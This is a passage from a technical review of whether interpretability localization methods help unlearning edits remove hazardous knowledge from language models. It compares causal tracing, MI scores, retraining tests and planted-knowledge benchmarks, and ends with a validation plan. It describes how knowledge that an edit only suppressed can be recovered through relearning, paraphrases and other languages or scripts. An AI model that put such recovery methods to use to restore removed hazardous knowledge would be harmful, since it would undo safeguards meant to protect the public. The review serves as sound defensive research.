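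Some components also have large effects on almost every task. Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task. *reward-lens* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that scores how helpful responses are. The MLPs that added most directly to the score were in the last three layers, but patching them had almost no effect, while patching the first two MLPs had the largest effects. This test used only one pair of responses for each quality, so it can't establish a general rule. Still, an editor who chose a layer by patching effect alone could edit a part that the model needs for every task. Patching the same components on unrelated questions would reveal this.

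Whether traced locations lead to better edits is a separate question, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found reasons for doubt.

### Applying these methods to hazardous knowledge

Causal tracing suits facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle." The researcher knows which tokens to corrupt and can read the result from one probability. A laboratory procedure has no single subject to corrupt and takes hundreds of tokens to describe.

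An editor could break a domain into single facts and test each one separately, for example by patching between two questions that differ only in the name of a virus and have one-word answers. Averaging over many such pairs would show where the model usually retrieves facts of that kind. The average could mislead if different facts depend on different layers. If half of them depended on layer 5 and half on layer 20, the average would show two moderate peaks, even though no fact depended on both layers. This approach also wouldn't test whether the model can combine the facts.

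The multiple-choice questions in WMDP provide short answers but add another complication. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, models first select an option by its content and then match it to a letter. A patch that changes the answer from A to C might therefore affect the matching step, which is the same for virology and geography. Reordering the options would help separate the two steps, because the right content then appears under a different letter.

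Researchers have adapted tracing to harmful behaviour that doesn't take the form of a simple fact. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, studied innocuous-looking prompts that led GPT-2 XL to produce toxic text, and traced the behaviour to early MLP layers. Editing those layers reduced the share of toxic outputs from 63% to 29%. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 78 to 106, which they treat as a loss of quality.

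Deleting at the traced locations gave a better trade-off than editing random early layers, so tracing helped in this case. But a dangerous procedure can consist entirely of ordinary words, unlike toxicity, which appears in the wording itself.

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) patched activations between harmful requests and near-identical harmless ones in six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They attribute harmful responses mainly to MLPs in late layers. These experiments compare next-token probabilities after each request, so they are better suited to finding what makes a model comply or refuse than stored knowledge. Changing a keyword can also alter the next token for reasons unrelated to harm.

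The differences they report between layers are also hard to interpret, because the intervention must have been less complete than their description suggests. They describe replacing all the activations at a layer with those from the harmless run. That would make every later layer compute exactly what it computed in the harmless run, so every layer would get the same maximum score. Their reported scores are instead near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last one.

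They also found no statistically significant effects for small groups of neurons, and inferred that a sparse set of neurons controls the behaviour. But the same result would be expected if the behaviour were spread over many neurons.

Hu and colleagues' experiments don't show that FALCON's choice of layer passes a test of this kind. Their MI score doesn't use the model's answers. To test the third premise, an editor could patch each layer's MLP between matched virology questions and check whether layer 7 affects the answers more than its neighbours do. A small effect at layer 7 would undermine the claim that FALCON found where the model stores the knowledge, though it wouldn't make FALCON a bad editing method.

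### The methods side by side

The costs below are for one layer or component unless the table gives another unit.

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Cost | Typical false positives | Typical false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget–retain MI | How strongly do paired activations depend on each other? | Meaningful pairs of forget-set and retain-set texts | One run per text, plus the estimate | Estimator bias; shared length or token position | Dependence in the variance that PCA discards |
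| Label MI or a probe | Could a reader of the activation tell the label? | Labelled texts matched for topic and style | One run per text, plus training or estimation | Topic, style, unused copies, memorization by the probe | Bits that matter only jointly, if measured singly; forms the probe can't read |
| Amnesic probing | Does the output change when someone erases a property? | Labelled texts | Repeated probe training, then one run per text | Damage from erasing related properties | Nonlinear information; use at an earlier layer |
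| Noising or ablation | Is the activation necessary? | Matched prompts, or one prompt for ablation | One run per prompt pair | Parts that every task needs | Components with backups |
| Denoising, including causal tracing | Is the activation sufficient? | Matched prompts, or one prompt plus noise | One run per prompt pair | Places that only pass information on | Components that work only together; dormant backups |
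| Attribution patching | Roughly how large would the patching effect be? | Matched prompts | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Overestimates where the response curves | Saturated attention; effects that nearly cancel |

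## Whether a correct location makes removal work better

The fourth premise of the case for MI-guided editing is that an edit at the right place removes knowledge better than the same edit elsewhere. Experimental results so far are mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. Some checked the model's answers straight after the edit, while others trained the edited model further and checked whether the old answers came back.

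### Telling removal from suppression

Deeb and Roger designed their retraining test to distinguish removal from suppression. They apply an unlearning method to facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrain the edited model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the edit removed the facts, relearning the year of one event won't help the model give the year of another. If the edit only suppressed answers of this kind, retraining can reverse the suppression for all the facts, including those left out of the retraining.

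They report the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{edited model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes forget-set text less likely and retain-set text more likely. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced retain-set accuracy by no more than 5%. These facts included event years, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions.

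An 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, the edited one would score 57%. Its margin over guessing would be about four fifths of the original model's, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in extra training. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. The model had originally scored close to 100%, so its recovery rate roughly equals its accuracy after retraining. That accuracy is hardly better than the 31% that a model never taught the birthdays reached after the same retraining. RMU's recovery rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger base their warning about planted facts on these results.

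Deeb and Roger also built a case in which they knew the true location. They taught a model invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82% on those to be kept. By these numbers the edit worked fairly well, even though it hadn't changed any weights in the layers that had learned the birthdays. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten back to 83%.

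So an edit in the wrong half of a network can produce a good score. This matters for FALCON because Hu and colleagues supported it with test scores and with attacks that don't change the weights. Deeb and Roger's experiment doesn't show that an edit in the right half would have lasted, because they don't report the reverse arrangement.

Passing the retraining test doesn't guarantee removal either. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the model, relearning some facts might not expose the others. Attackers also have other ways of recovering suppressed knowledge, so a low recovery rate is a minimum requirement.

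### Tracing and the success of an edit

The best-known evidence against premise 4 is *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which compared causal tracing with editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, could already complete. Tracing gave each fact a score at each layer. The study used ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues' paper on tracing, to replace each true fact with a false one at each of nine layers in turn. ROME changes one MLP's output weights so that a subject's name retrieves a new answer.

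The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. It should have been positive if tracing located the right place to edit. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

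That last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably came from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. The study's other experiments are stronger evidence because they covered five editing tasks and four editing methods, and the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it accounted for at most another 3.2%.

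Of the five tasks, the closest to unlearning was erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely. Tracing didn't help there either. It helped most clearly, by about 3%, when the edit had to make the model answer correctly from a prompt with a noised subject. That task has the same set-up as causal tracing and little practical use.

The study's explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and that an edit at one layer can override information from several others. The traces placed many of the facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits around layer 6 still changed them.

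Overriding a fact is enough to correct a model's mistake, but someone removing dangerous knowledge needs the old fact to be gone. The rewrite score doesn't measure whether it is. The erasure task has the same limitation, because an edit that only blocked the right answer would have counted as a success.

### Looking up a fact and extracting the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that location does matter once someone tries to undo the edit. They divided localization methods into two kinds. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, scores a component by its effect on the final answer. The other kind identifies the steps a model uses to recall a fact, so that the edit can target the step that looks it up. In their account, MLP layers first add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and later components extract the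 relevant one and turn it into an answer.

Their main data set paired each of 1,567 athletes with one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They were therefore looking for a jump in usable information rather than in MI. For more varied facts, where a probe has no fixed set of answers to learn, they used a form of patching to find the MLPs that supplied the extraction components.

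They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the components that each localization method had selected. They gave most methods the same number of trainable weights, so the lookup edits didn't do better just because they changed more of the model.

When the questions changed from sentence completion to multiple choice, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful extent. Their accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% ahead of the other localized edits. The team next retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half, following Deeb and Roger. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. (If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among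 three sports, which is possible because the edit had taught the model specific wrong answers.)

The probe results were similar. After the edits guided by output tracing, probes at the early layers could still recover the athlete's original sport almost perfectly. They recovered it least often after lookup edits, and the new sport could be detected at earlier layers. This is weaker evidence than the retraining result because the team had also used probes to choose the layers.

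The evidence that the right location makes an edit last comes from one task, with at most 64 athletes at a time and three possible answers. When the team changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining brought the answers back wherever they had made the edit. This was expected, because a model that relearns "basketball" for half of the players can apply it to the rest. On the more varied facts, retraining recovered nothing after any of the edits.

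### How both results can be true

The two studies agree about causal tracing. Guo, Syed and colleagues found that edits at sites chosen by output tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which they say confirms the earlier doubts. They add a different kind of location and a harder test.

An edit's location can make no difference to the first test but determine the result of the second. Suppose an MLP at layer 6 looks up an athlete's sport, and a component at layer 20 turns it into an answer. An editor could fine-tune layer 20 until the model answers "baseball" for a set of basketball players. The rewrite score would be excellent, but layer 20 would still receive "basketball" for each player. If the component there handles all these athletes in the same way, retraining it on half of them would also restore the correct answers for the other half. An edit that overwrote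 the athletes' entries at layer 6 would get the same rewrite score, but retraining on some athletes would leave the others' entries overwritten.

Output tracing can favour layer 20 in this example because that component has a large, direct effect on every answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues examined which weights each edit had relied on and found that output tracing and unrestricted fine-tuning both affected a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components.

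The studies also used different editing methods and models, which may account for part of the difference. But the example suggests that an MI score would have to distinguish a layer that looks up facts from one where an edit merely disrupts the answer.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

When an edit to an ordinary model fails, the localization method may have found the wrong place, or editing the right place may not help. Nobody can tell which without knowing where the knowledge is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would learn which facts.

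They divided 1,200 invented people, each with a name, email address, birth city, phone number, driver's licence number and other details, into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the weights outside the token embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks, with no overlap between groups. They then further trained two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The mutual information between the weights and the facts about these people must therefore lie almost entirely in the assigned weights, though later updates to other weights could pick up faint traces.

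Even planted knowledge needed many weights. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized the details well enough to use. At 5%, a group of about 200 people occupied up to 350 million weights in the larger model.

Three of the groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues then applied three existing methods. AlphaEdit rewrites facts in the MLPs at layers 4 to 8, a range taken from earlier tracing work. MemFlex finds modules where the gradients for the forget and retain sets differ. SimNPO makes the forget-set answers less likely and doesn't choose a location. The fourth method, OracleGrad, was plain gradient difference, except that it received the true forget-set mask and changed only the weights in it.

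They measured localization precision as the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask shows stronger signs of editing than a random weight outside it. A precision of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signs included how far a weight moved and whether it moved back towards its value before the planting, and they scored each method on whichever measure gave it the highest precision. These are the results for email addresses, where "recall" is the share of an answer's tokens that the edited model still predicted correctly.

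| Model | Method | Recall, forget set (%) | Recall, retain set (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| | SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
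| | SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

OracleGrad's high precision is expected, since it could change only the right weights. No existing method reached a precision above 0.516 for any kind of detail in either model, not even SimNPO, which removed most of the answers.

The team retrained the edited models on a separate set of people whose details they had memorized, then counted how many of 100 forgotten people had details leak at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO less, and OracleGrad least. Before this retraining, MemFlex and OracleGrad had both reduced the 7B model's recall of the forgotten addresses to 1.6%, so the ordinary test couldn't distinguish an imprecise edit from a precise one.

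Precision only partly predicts durability. SimNPO was as durable as OracleGrad for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model despite a precision of 0.500. SimNPO's resistance may partly reflect damage to the model, at least at 7B, where it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points. Such damage can't explain the 1B results, where the loss was under 3 points.

### What the planted masks can and cannot test

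The masks are random, so every eligible layer contains about the same share of the planted knowledge, and scores near 0.5 therefore don't show that AlphaEdit chose the wrong layers. Suppose a model has two layers of 200 weights, each with 30 weights in the forget mask. An edit that changes all of one layer and none of the other changes half the masked weights and half the unmasked ones, which gives a precision of 0.5 whichever layer is edited.

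A perfect method for choosing layers would therefore score no better than chance on this benchmark, and so would FALCON's choice of layer. The scores do show that AlphaEdit and MemFlex fail to single out the right weights within the components they edit. Boglioni and colleagues checked this separately and found no better precision within those components. They didn't run causal tracing on their own models, so the results don't test tracing.

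OracleGrad's success is good evidence that a correct location can help, but the methods it was compared with used different loss functions as well as different locations. Running gradient difference with no mask, and again with a random mask of the same size that excludes the knowledge, would isolate the effect of location. The unmasked run is especially important because Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference could make planted birthdays hard to recover without any information about their location.

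The design also makes a selective edit easier than it would be in practice. Because the model learned details about the forget and retain groups in separate weights, an edit confined to the forget mask can't change the weights assigned to the retain group. In each test, the model also had to forget one kind of detail, such as email addresses, and keep a different kind, because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind. A method could therefore do well by suppressing email addresses in general.

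An ordinary model may not store knowledge in anything like a random 5% of its weights. Nobody chose where it learned virology, and the weights involved are probably also used for harmless biology. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memory in ordinary models may not always be very localized. They also tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, which are closer to the units that interpretability researchers study. Models memorized about as well with these as with scattered masks, but the benchmark uses the scattered ones.

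Personal details are also a poor stand-in for a hazardous domain, because a model that loses an arbitrary licence number can't reconstruct it from the knowledge that remains.

Boglioni and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) and the earlier study of editing as evidence that an edit's success doesn't depend causally on changing the parameters that localization methods select. The OracleGrad result is compatible with this, because existing methods may choose parameters badly even if a perfect choice would help.

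### Layers chosen by causal effect

Several recent unlearning methods choose layers by scores other than MI. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, use causal tracing, but they don't simply take the layers with the highest scores:

1. They trace 1,000 general factual statements and average the effect of each layer's MLP.
2. They list the ten layers with the largest effects, in order of depth.
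3. Starting from the middle of the list and moving deeper, they take the first run of four adjacent layers in which at least three are on the list.

They start in the middle because, in their view, the first few high-scoring layers process generic features and the last few begin to pass facts on to attention, which makes both ends of the range poor places to edit.

In Fang and colleagues' ablation, this procedure selected layers 6 to 9. They then ran the same edit on other groups of layers. Edits at layers 12 to 15 and 21 to 24 failed to remove the knowledge effectively, while any choice within layers 4 to 9 gave a similar balance of forgetting and retention. These results support the claim that the choice of layer matters, but they also suggest that it needn't be exact. FALCON lacks this kind of comparison, but its layer 7 falls within the 4 to 9 range, as does ROME's default of layer 6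 in GPT-J. If the same holds for FALCON's edit, an MI estimate precise enough to rank layer 7 above layer 5 would improve the result very little.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* doesn't conflict with this result, because the two concern different uses of tracing. In the earlier study, tracing a single fact didn't help to choose which layer to edit to change that fact. KUDA averages traces over many facts to find a region that suits the model as a whole. Fang and colleagues report that the averages were distributed across layers in nearly the same way for general facts and for questions about Harry Potter and BBC news, and they use this to justify tracing each model only once.

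If the profile is the same whatever the subject, it is convenient to use but can't distinguish virology from football, which weakens any claim to have located dangerous knowledge. It indicates roughly where the model retrieves facts of any kind, and a rule based on depth alone might work as well.

Tracing also takes a long time. For Zephyr-7B it took 2 hours and 10 minutes, while one round of the edit, including preparation, took about 18 minutes. The team could have used the tracing time to run the edit on seven different groups of layers and compare the results, not counting the time for evaluation.

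Fang and colleagues also criticize choosing layers by entanglement. A layer's output combines the contributions of its attention and its MLP, so a score computed from that output may single out a layer because of its attention rather than its MLP. This objection applies to FALCON's MI score if the score is computed from the residual stream. Measuring each MLP's output separately would address the problem.

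On Zephyr-7B, though, KUDA's more elaborate layer selection didn't clearly improve the edit. After KUDA, accuracy was 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, 26.8% on WMDP-Cyber and 57.1% on MMLU. In the same team's run of RMU, whose layers were chosen by trial and error, the figures were 29.2%, 27.9% and 56.9%. KUDA did much better than RMU on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, but the two methods also differ in their loss and in how they protect the retain set, so layer selection may not explain the gain.

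### Layers chosen by gradient size

Guo, Wen and colleagues, in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, rank layers by "knowledge density". For layer $\ell$ with weights $\theta_\ell$, it is the average size of the gradient on the forget set:

$$K_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(x,y)\rVert_1\right]$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on the answer $y$ to question $x$, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. The reasoning is that a layer with larger gradients contains more of what the model has to forget.

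A large gradient means that small changes to the layer's weights would change the answer a lot. That can be true whether the layer stores the fact or only passes it on. For example, the scores rise sharply in the last two layers. Guo, Wen and colleagues suspect this is because those layers help produce the output, and they exclude them from the selection. The exclusion is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about where the knowledge is, which the score was meant to supply.

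The KUnBR method first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then takes a block of high-density layers from the edited model, inserts it into the original model, and trains the block again with everything else frozen. This is meant to stop other edited layers from suppressing the answer, which would leave the block with little to learn from. After training, the block goes back into the edited model, and the process repeats with the next block.

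The finished edits withstood Deeb and Roger's retraining test unusually well. These are accuracies for Llama 3 8B on the WMDP questions with less overlap, where the original model scored 65.6%:

| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining on other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 30.5 | 62.4 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.9 |
| KUnBR | 29.2 | 38.8 |

All three edits look equally good in the first column. KUnBR's result in the second column is among the best evidence that an edit can do more than suppress an answer. The knowledge in that test came from the model's original training.

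Guo, Wen and colleagues compared their density rule for choosing layers with choosing blocks near the output, choosing blocks near the input, and treating all blocks equally. The density rule lowered accuracy on the forget set most, and choosing blocks near the output hardly lowered it at all. But the comparison covers only accuracy before retraining, so it doesn't show which choice of layers made the removal last.

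A separate experiment on event years raises further doubts about whether selecting blocks by density helps. With the model divided into four blocks, accuracy after retraining was 25.9% when the top quarter by density was selected, 45.6% for the top half and 25.9% for the top three quarters. If these shares refer to all four blocks, the last setting edits every block except the final one, which is excluded, so it makes no selection by density. Yet it did as well as choosing the single densest block. The worse result for the top half is too large to be explained by chance on a test of about 157 questions, and it has no obvious explanation. KUnBR may owe its durability mainly to editing each block in isolation.

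### Layers chosen by steering features

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a much earlier layer, layer 3 of the 26-layer chat model Gemma-2-2b-it. They tried layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. At each one, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most active on cybersecurity text, then changed those features while the model answered WMDP-Cyber questions. The drop in accuracy was largest at layer 3 and became smaller with depth.

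The drop doesn't show that layer 3 holds cybersecurity knowledge, because the comparison measured only forgetting. In a later test, Wang and colleagues steered a single cybersecurity feature, and accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell from 37.6% to 29.9%, or to 27.1% with stronger steering. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.8% to 35.8% and 25.1% respectively, the latter equivalent to guessing, and scores on tests of truthfulness and arithmetic fell to zero. Steering at this strength disabled the model generally, so a rule that picks the layer with the largest drop on hazardous questions could simply pick the layer where steering does the most general damage.

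The paper's own method changes weights instead and did far better, lowering WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 23.9% and leaving MMLU accuracy at 55.6%. But every weight-editing method in the comparison changed MLP weights in layers 1 to 3, so the results don't show whether editing those layers works better than editing others.

### Why the chosen layers differ

The scores, the models and the tests all vary between these studies:

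| Work | Score used to choose | Choice | What they compared across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Lowest estimated forget–retain MI | Layer 7 of 32; layer 3 of 16 | MI; gradient conflict at the two extremes |
| Fang and colleagues | High causal effect of MLPs, avoiding the ends of the range | Layers 6–9 | Forgetting and retention |
| Guo, Wen and colleagues | Largest gradients on the forget set, excluding the last two layers | Varies | Forgetting |
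| Wang and colleagues | Largest drop in accuracy under steering | Layer 3 of 26 | Forgetting |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the chosen layers are expressed as a fraction of each model's depth. Layer 7 of 32, layer 3 of 16 and ROME's layer 6 of 28 are all about a fifth of the way up. Layer 3 of 26 is earlier, at 12%, but Wang and colleagues tested only every fourth layer, and their next candidate was at 27%. Differences between models therefore don't explain much of the disagreement.

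The targets don't seem to explain much either, at least for causal effects, since Fang and colleagues found similar profiles for quite different subjects. But they didn't profile biology and cybersecurity separately, and a profile for dangerous procedures might look different from one for short facts.

The criteria and the tests probably matter most. A score that rewards only forgetting favours layers where an intervention does a lot of damage. Rewarding retention as well shifts the choice towards layers where the forget and retain sets are easier to separate. Durable removal may require intervening on the layers that look up the facts, wherever those are, but only Guo, Syed and colleagues compared locations by durability.

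Early edits also have an advantage unrelated to where knowledge is stored. An edit at layer 5 of 32 passes through 27 more layers that were trained on unedited inputs, so it can spoil an answer that depends on weights in much later layers. An edit at layer 28 passes through only four. This difference alone could make early edits look more effective in every one of these comparisons.

Retraining would help distinguish the two explanations. If early layers hold the knowledge, edits there should survive Deeb and Roger's test better than edits at later layers that give the same accuracy before retraining. If early edits only disturb the input to later layers, the forgotten answers should return just as easily as after later edits.

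## What reliable localization for safety editing would require

An edit can score well whether the knowledge is stored at the edited layer, somewhere else, or all over the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that a good score doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization score is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there at all, or whether another place would have been better. Before someone could rely on a localization claim for a safety edit, it would have to pass several tests, each of which catches a different mistake.

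| Requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The claim names the estimand and the unit (a layer, position, neuron or set of weights) | Measuring one thing, such as overlap between texts, and concluding another, such as storage |
| The MI profile stands out from the profile for shuffled data | Estimator bias that varies from layer to layer |
| The method finds knowledge planted in known weights | Trusting a method because it agrees with another method that is also wrong |
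| Removing the component disables the knowledge, and restoring its activity brings the knowledge back | Information that the model carries but doesn't use |
| The effect extends to paraphrases, other languages and open-ended tasks | An edit that blocks only one way of asking |
| The edit beats the same edit at randomly chosen sites | A location that is no better than any other |
| The model keeps its ability in neighbouring benign subjects | General damage that looks like removal |
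| The knowledge doesn't return quickly with further training | Suppression that looks like removal |

Planted knowledge provides a known right answer for testing localization methods. Without one, a researcher can only compare one method with another. Boglioni and colleagues call this comparison circular, since agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is correct.

### Beating a random site

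The comparison with random sites is easy to get wrong. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to pick the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head. Steering these heads improved the answers much more than steering 16 random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

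That advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit separately for each set of heads. Random sets then often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. They also tried 24 single heads drawn at random. Five were just as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The first comparison was misleading because the steering vectors came from the same activation statistics as the probes, so steering worked best on the heads that the probes ranked highly. FALCON could have a similar problem. Tuning its edit at layer 7 and then using the same settings at layer 20 would give layer 7 an unfair advantage. A fair test would involve tuning the edit separately at each site. A specific fact may be harder to change from arbitrary sites than a general behaviour like truthfulness, but whoever edits the model would have to show that.

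### Other ways of asking

A component can pass causal tests of both necessity and sufficiency and still matter for only one kind of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that were necessary and sufficient for one fact in one question format but had little effect on anything else. In a test on countries' official languages in a 7-billion-parameter model, switching off a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When they replaced the country's name with placeholder tokens and copied in the set's activations from a normal run, the model recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy.

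An editor who located virology knowledge using only multiple-choice questions could therefore find only the parts of the network that the model uses to answer such questions. Reasoning in steps also gives the model another way to reach an answer. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the sets for facts about landmarks cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Elhelo and colleagues searched specifically for sets with these properties, and they caution that their method doesn't count how many sets can supply a given fact.

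Unlearning experiments show the same weakness in edited models' answers. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that edits aimed at one form of question about well-known people left much of the knowledge available in other forms. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), edited models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on rephrased ones. Open-ended questions can also reveal when an edit damages more than the target knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods and found that some edited models scored low on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, as intended, but gave malformed answers to open-ended ones. Those edits had damaged the models' ability to write, which the multiple-choice scores didn't reveal.

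The largest gaps are between languages. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models new facts in one language, unlearned them in that language and tested them in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They measured what was left as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

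where each $p$ is the average probability that a model gives the right answer, and the reference model never learned the facts. An $R$ of 0 means that nothing is left, and 1 means that the edit changed nothing. After RMU, $R$ was about 0 in the language of the edit, but only 18% of the other languages reached 0.1 or less, and in the worst language $R$ was 0.75.

In one example, unlearning an answer in one script left it almost intact in another. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, the probability of the right answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) also found knowledge remaining in languages the edit hadn't covered, whichever language served as the base for comparison.

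An average over languages can hide these gaps. Skow and colleagues found that average removal with gradient difference was above 100%, because the edited model did worse than the reference model in some languages. Yet $R$ was still 0.26 in the worst language. Evaluations should report the worst result because an attacker can choose the language.

### A validation plan for a 32-layer model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether they can use an MI score to choose which layer to edit when removing virology knowledge from a 32-layer model with about 7 billion parameters. The pass marks below are judgement calls, but the sample sizes are matched to the noise.

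1. Write down the claim before editing anything. It might be that the score selects layer 7, that the unit is that layer's MLP weights, and that an edit there will rank among the best three of the 32.
2. Shuffle the data 100 times and compute all 32 scores each time. If the developer tested each layer separately at the 5% level, and the layers' errors were independent, there would be an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The developer should instead express each score relative to its layer's shuffled mean and spread, and take the most extreme layer from each shuffle. The real score at layer 7 should be more extreme than at least 95 of those 100 values. The calibration check with a known MI at every layer belongs here too.
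3. Make eight copies of the model and train invented facts into the MLP of a different, randomly chosen layer in each. In LACUNA, each group of 200 people had 5% of the eligible weights. One such MLP has only about 2% of the model's weights, so 50 people would be a more sensible number. The method should place the right layer among its top three in all eight copies.
4. Take 500 pairs of matched virology questions and patch the layer in both directions. Removing its contribution should cost the model at least half of its margin over guessing, while accuracy on unrelated questions falls by no more than 3 points. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run should recover at least half of the loss.
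5. Run the same edit at all 32 layers, trying five settings at each. If one edit takes 18 minutes, as a round of Fang and colleagues' method did on Zephyr-7B, the 160 edits take 48 hours, plus the time for evaluation.
6. Discard any edit that costs more than 3 points in introductory virology, immunology or another neighbouring subject. A subject with 100 questions is too small for this, because its standard error is about 5 points. With 1,000 questions it is about 1.5.
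7. Apply Deeb and Roger's retraining test to the remaining edits, and rank the layers by accuracy on the held-out facts. With 1,000 held-out questions, two layers within about 4 points of each other are effectively tied.
8. Test the edit at layer 7 with five paraphrases of each question, open-ended answers, step-by-step reasoning and ten languages in several scripts. $R$ should be at most 0.1 in every one of them.

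Eight successes out of eight in step 3 would be only modest evidence of reliability. A method that finds the right layer just 69% of the time would get all eight right one time in 20. To rule out a success rate below 90% with the same confidence, the developer would need 29 successes in a row. Deeb and Roger also found that facts learned in extra training can behave differently from facts learned in pre-training, so success in step 3 is necessary but not sufficient to show that the method is reliable.

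Step 4 restores activations because restoring weights would not show where the knowledge was stored. If an edit changed only layer 7, restoring that layer's original weights would rebuild the original model, and the knowledge would return no matter where the model had stored it.

After step 5, the developer no longer needs MI for this model, because the search has already found the best layer. The plan is meant to show whether the score can be trusted on other models, where editing every layer would be impractical.

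### How evidence accumulates over models

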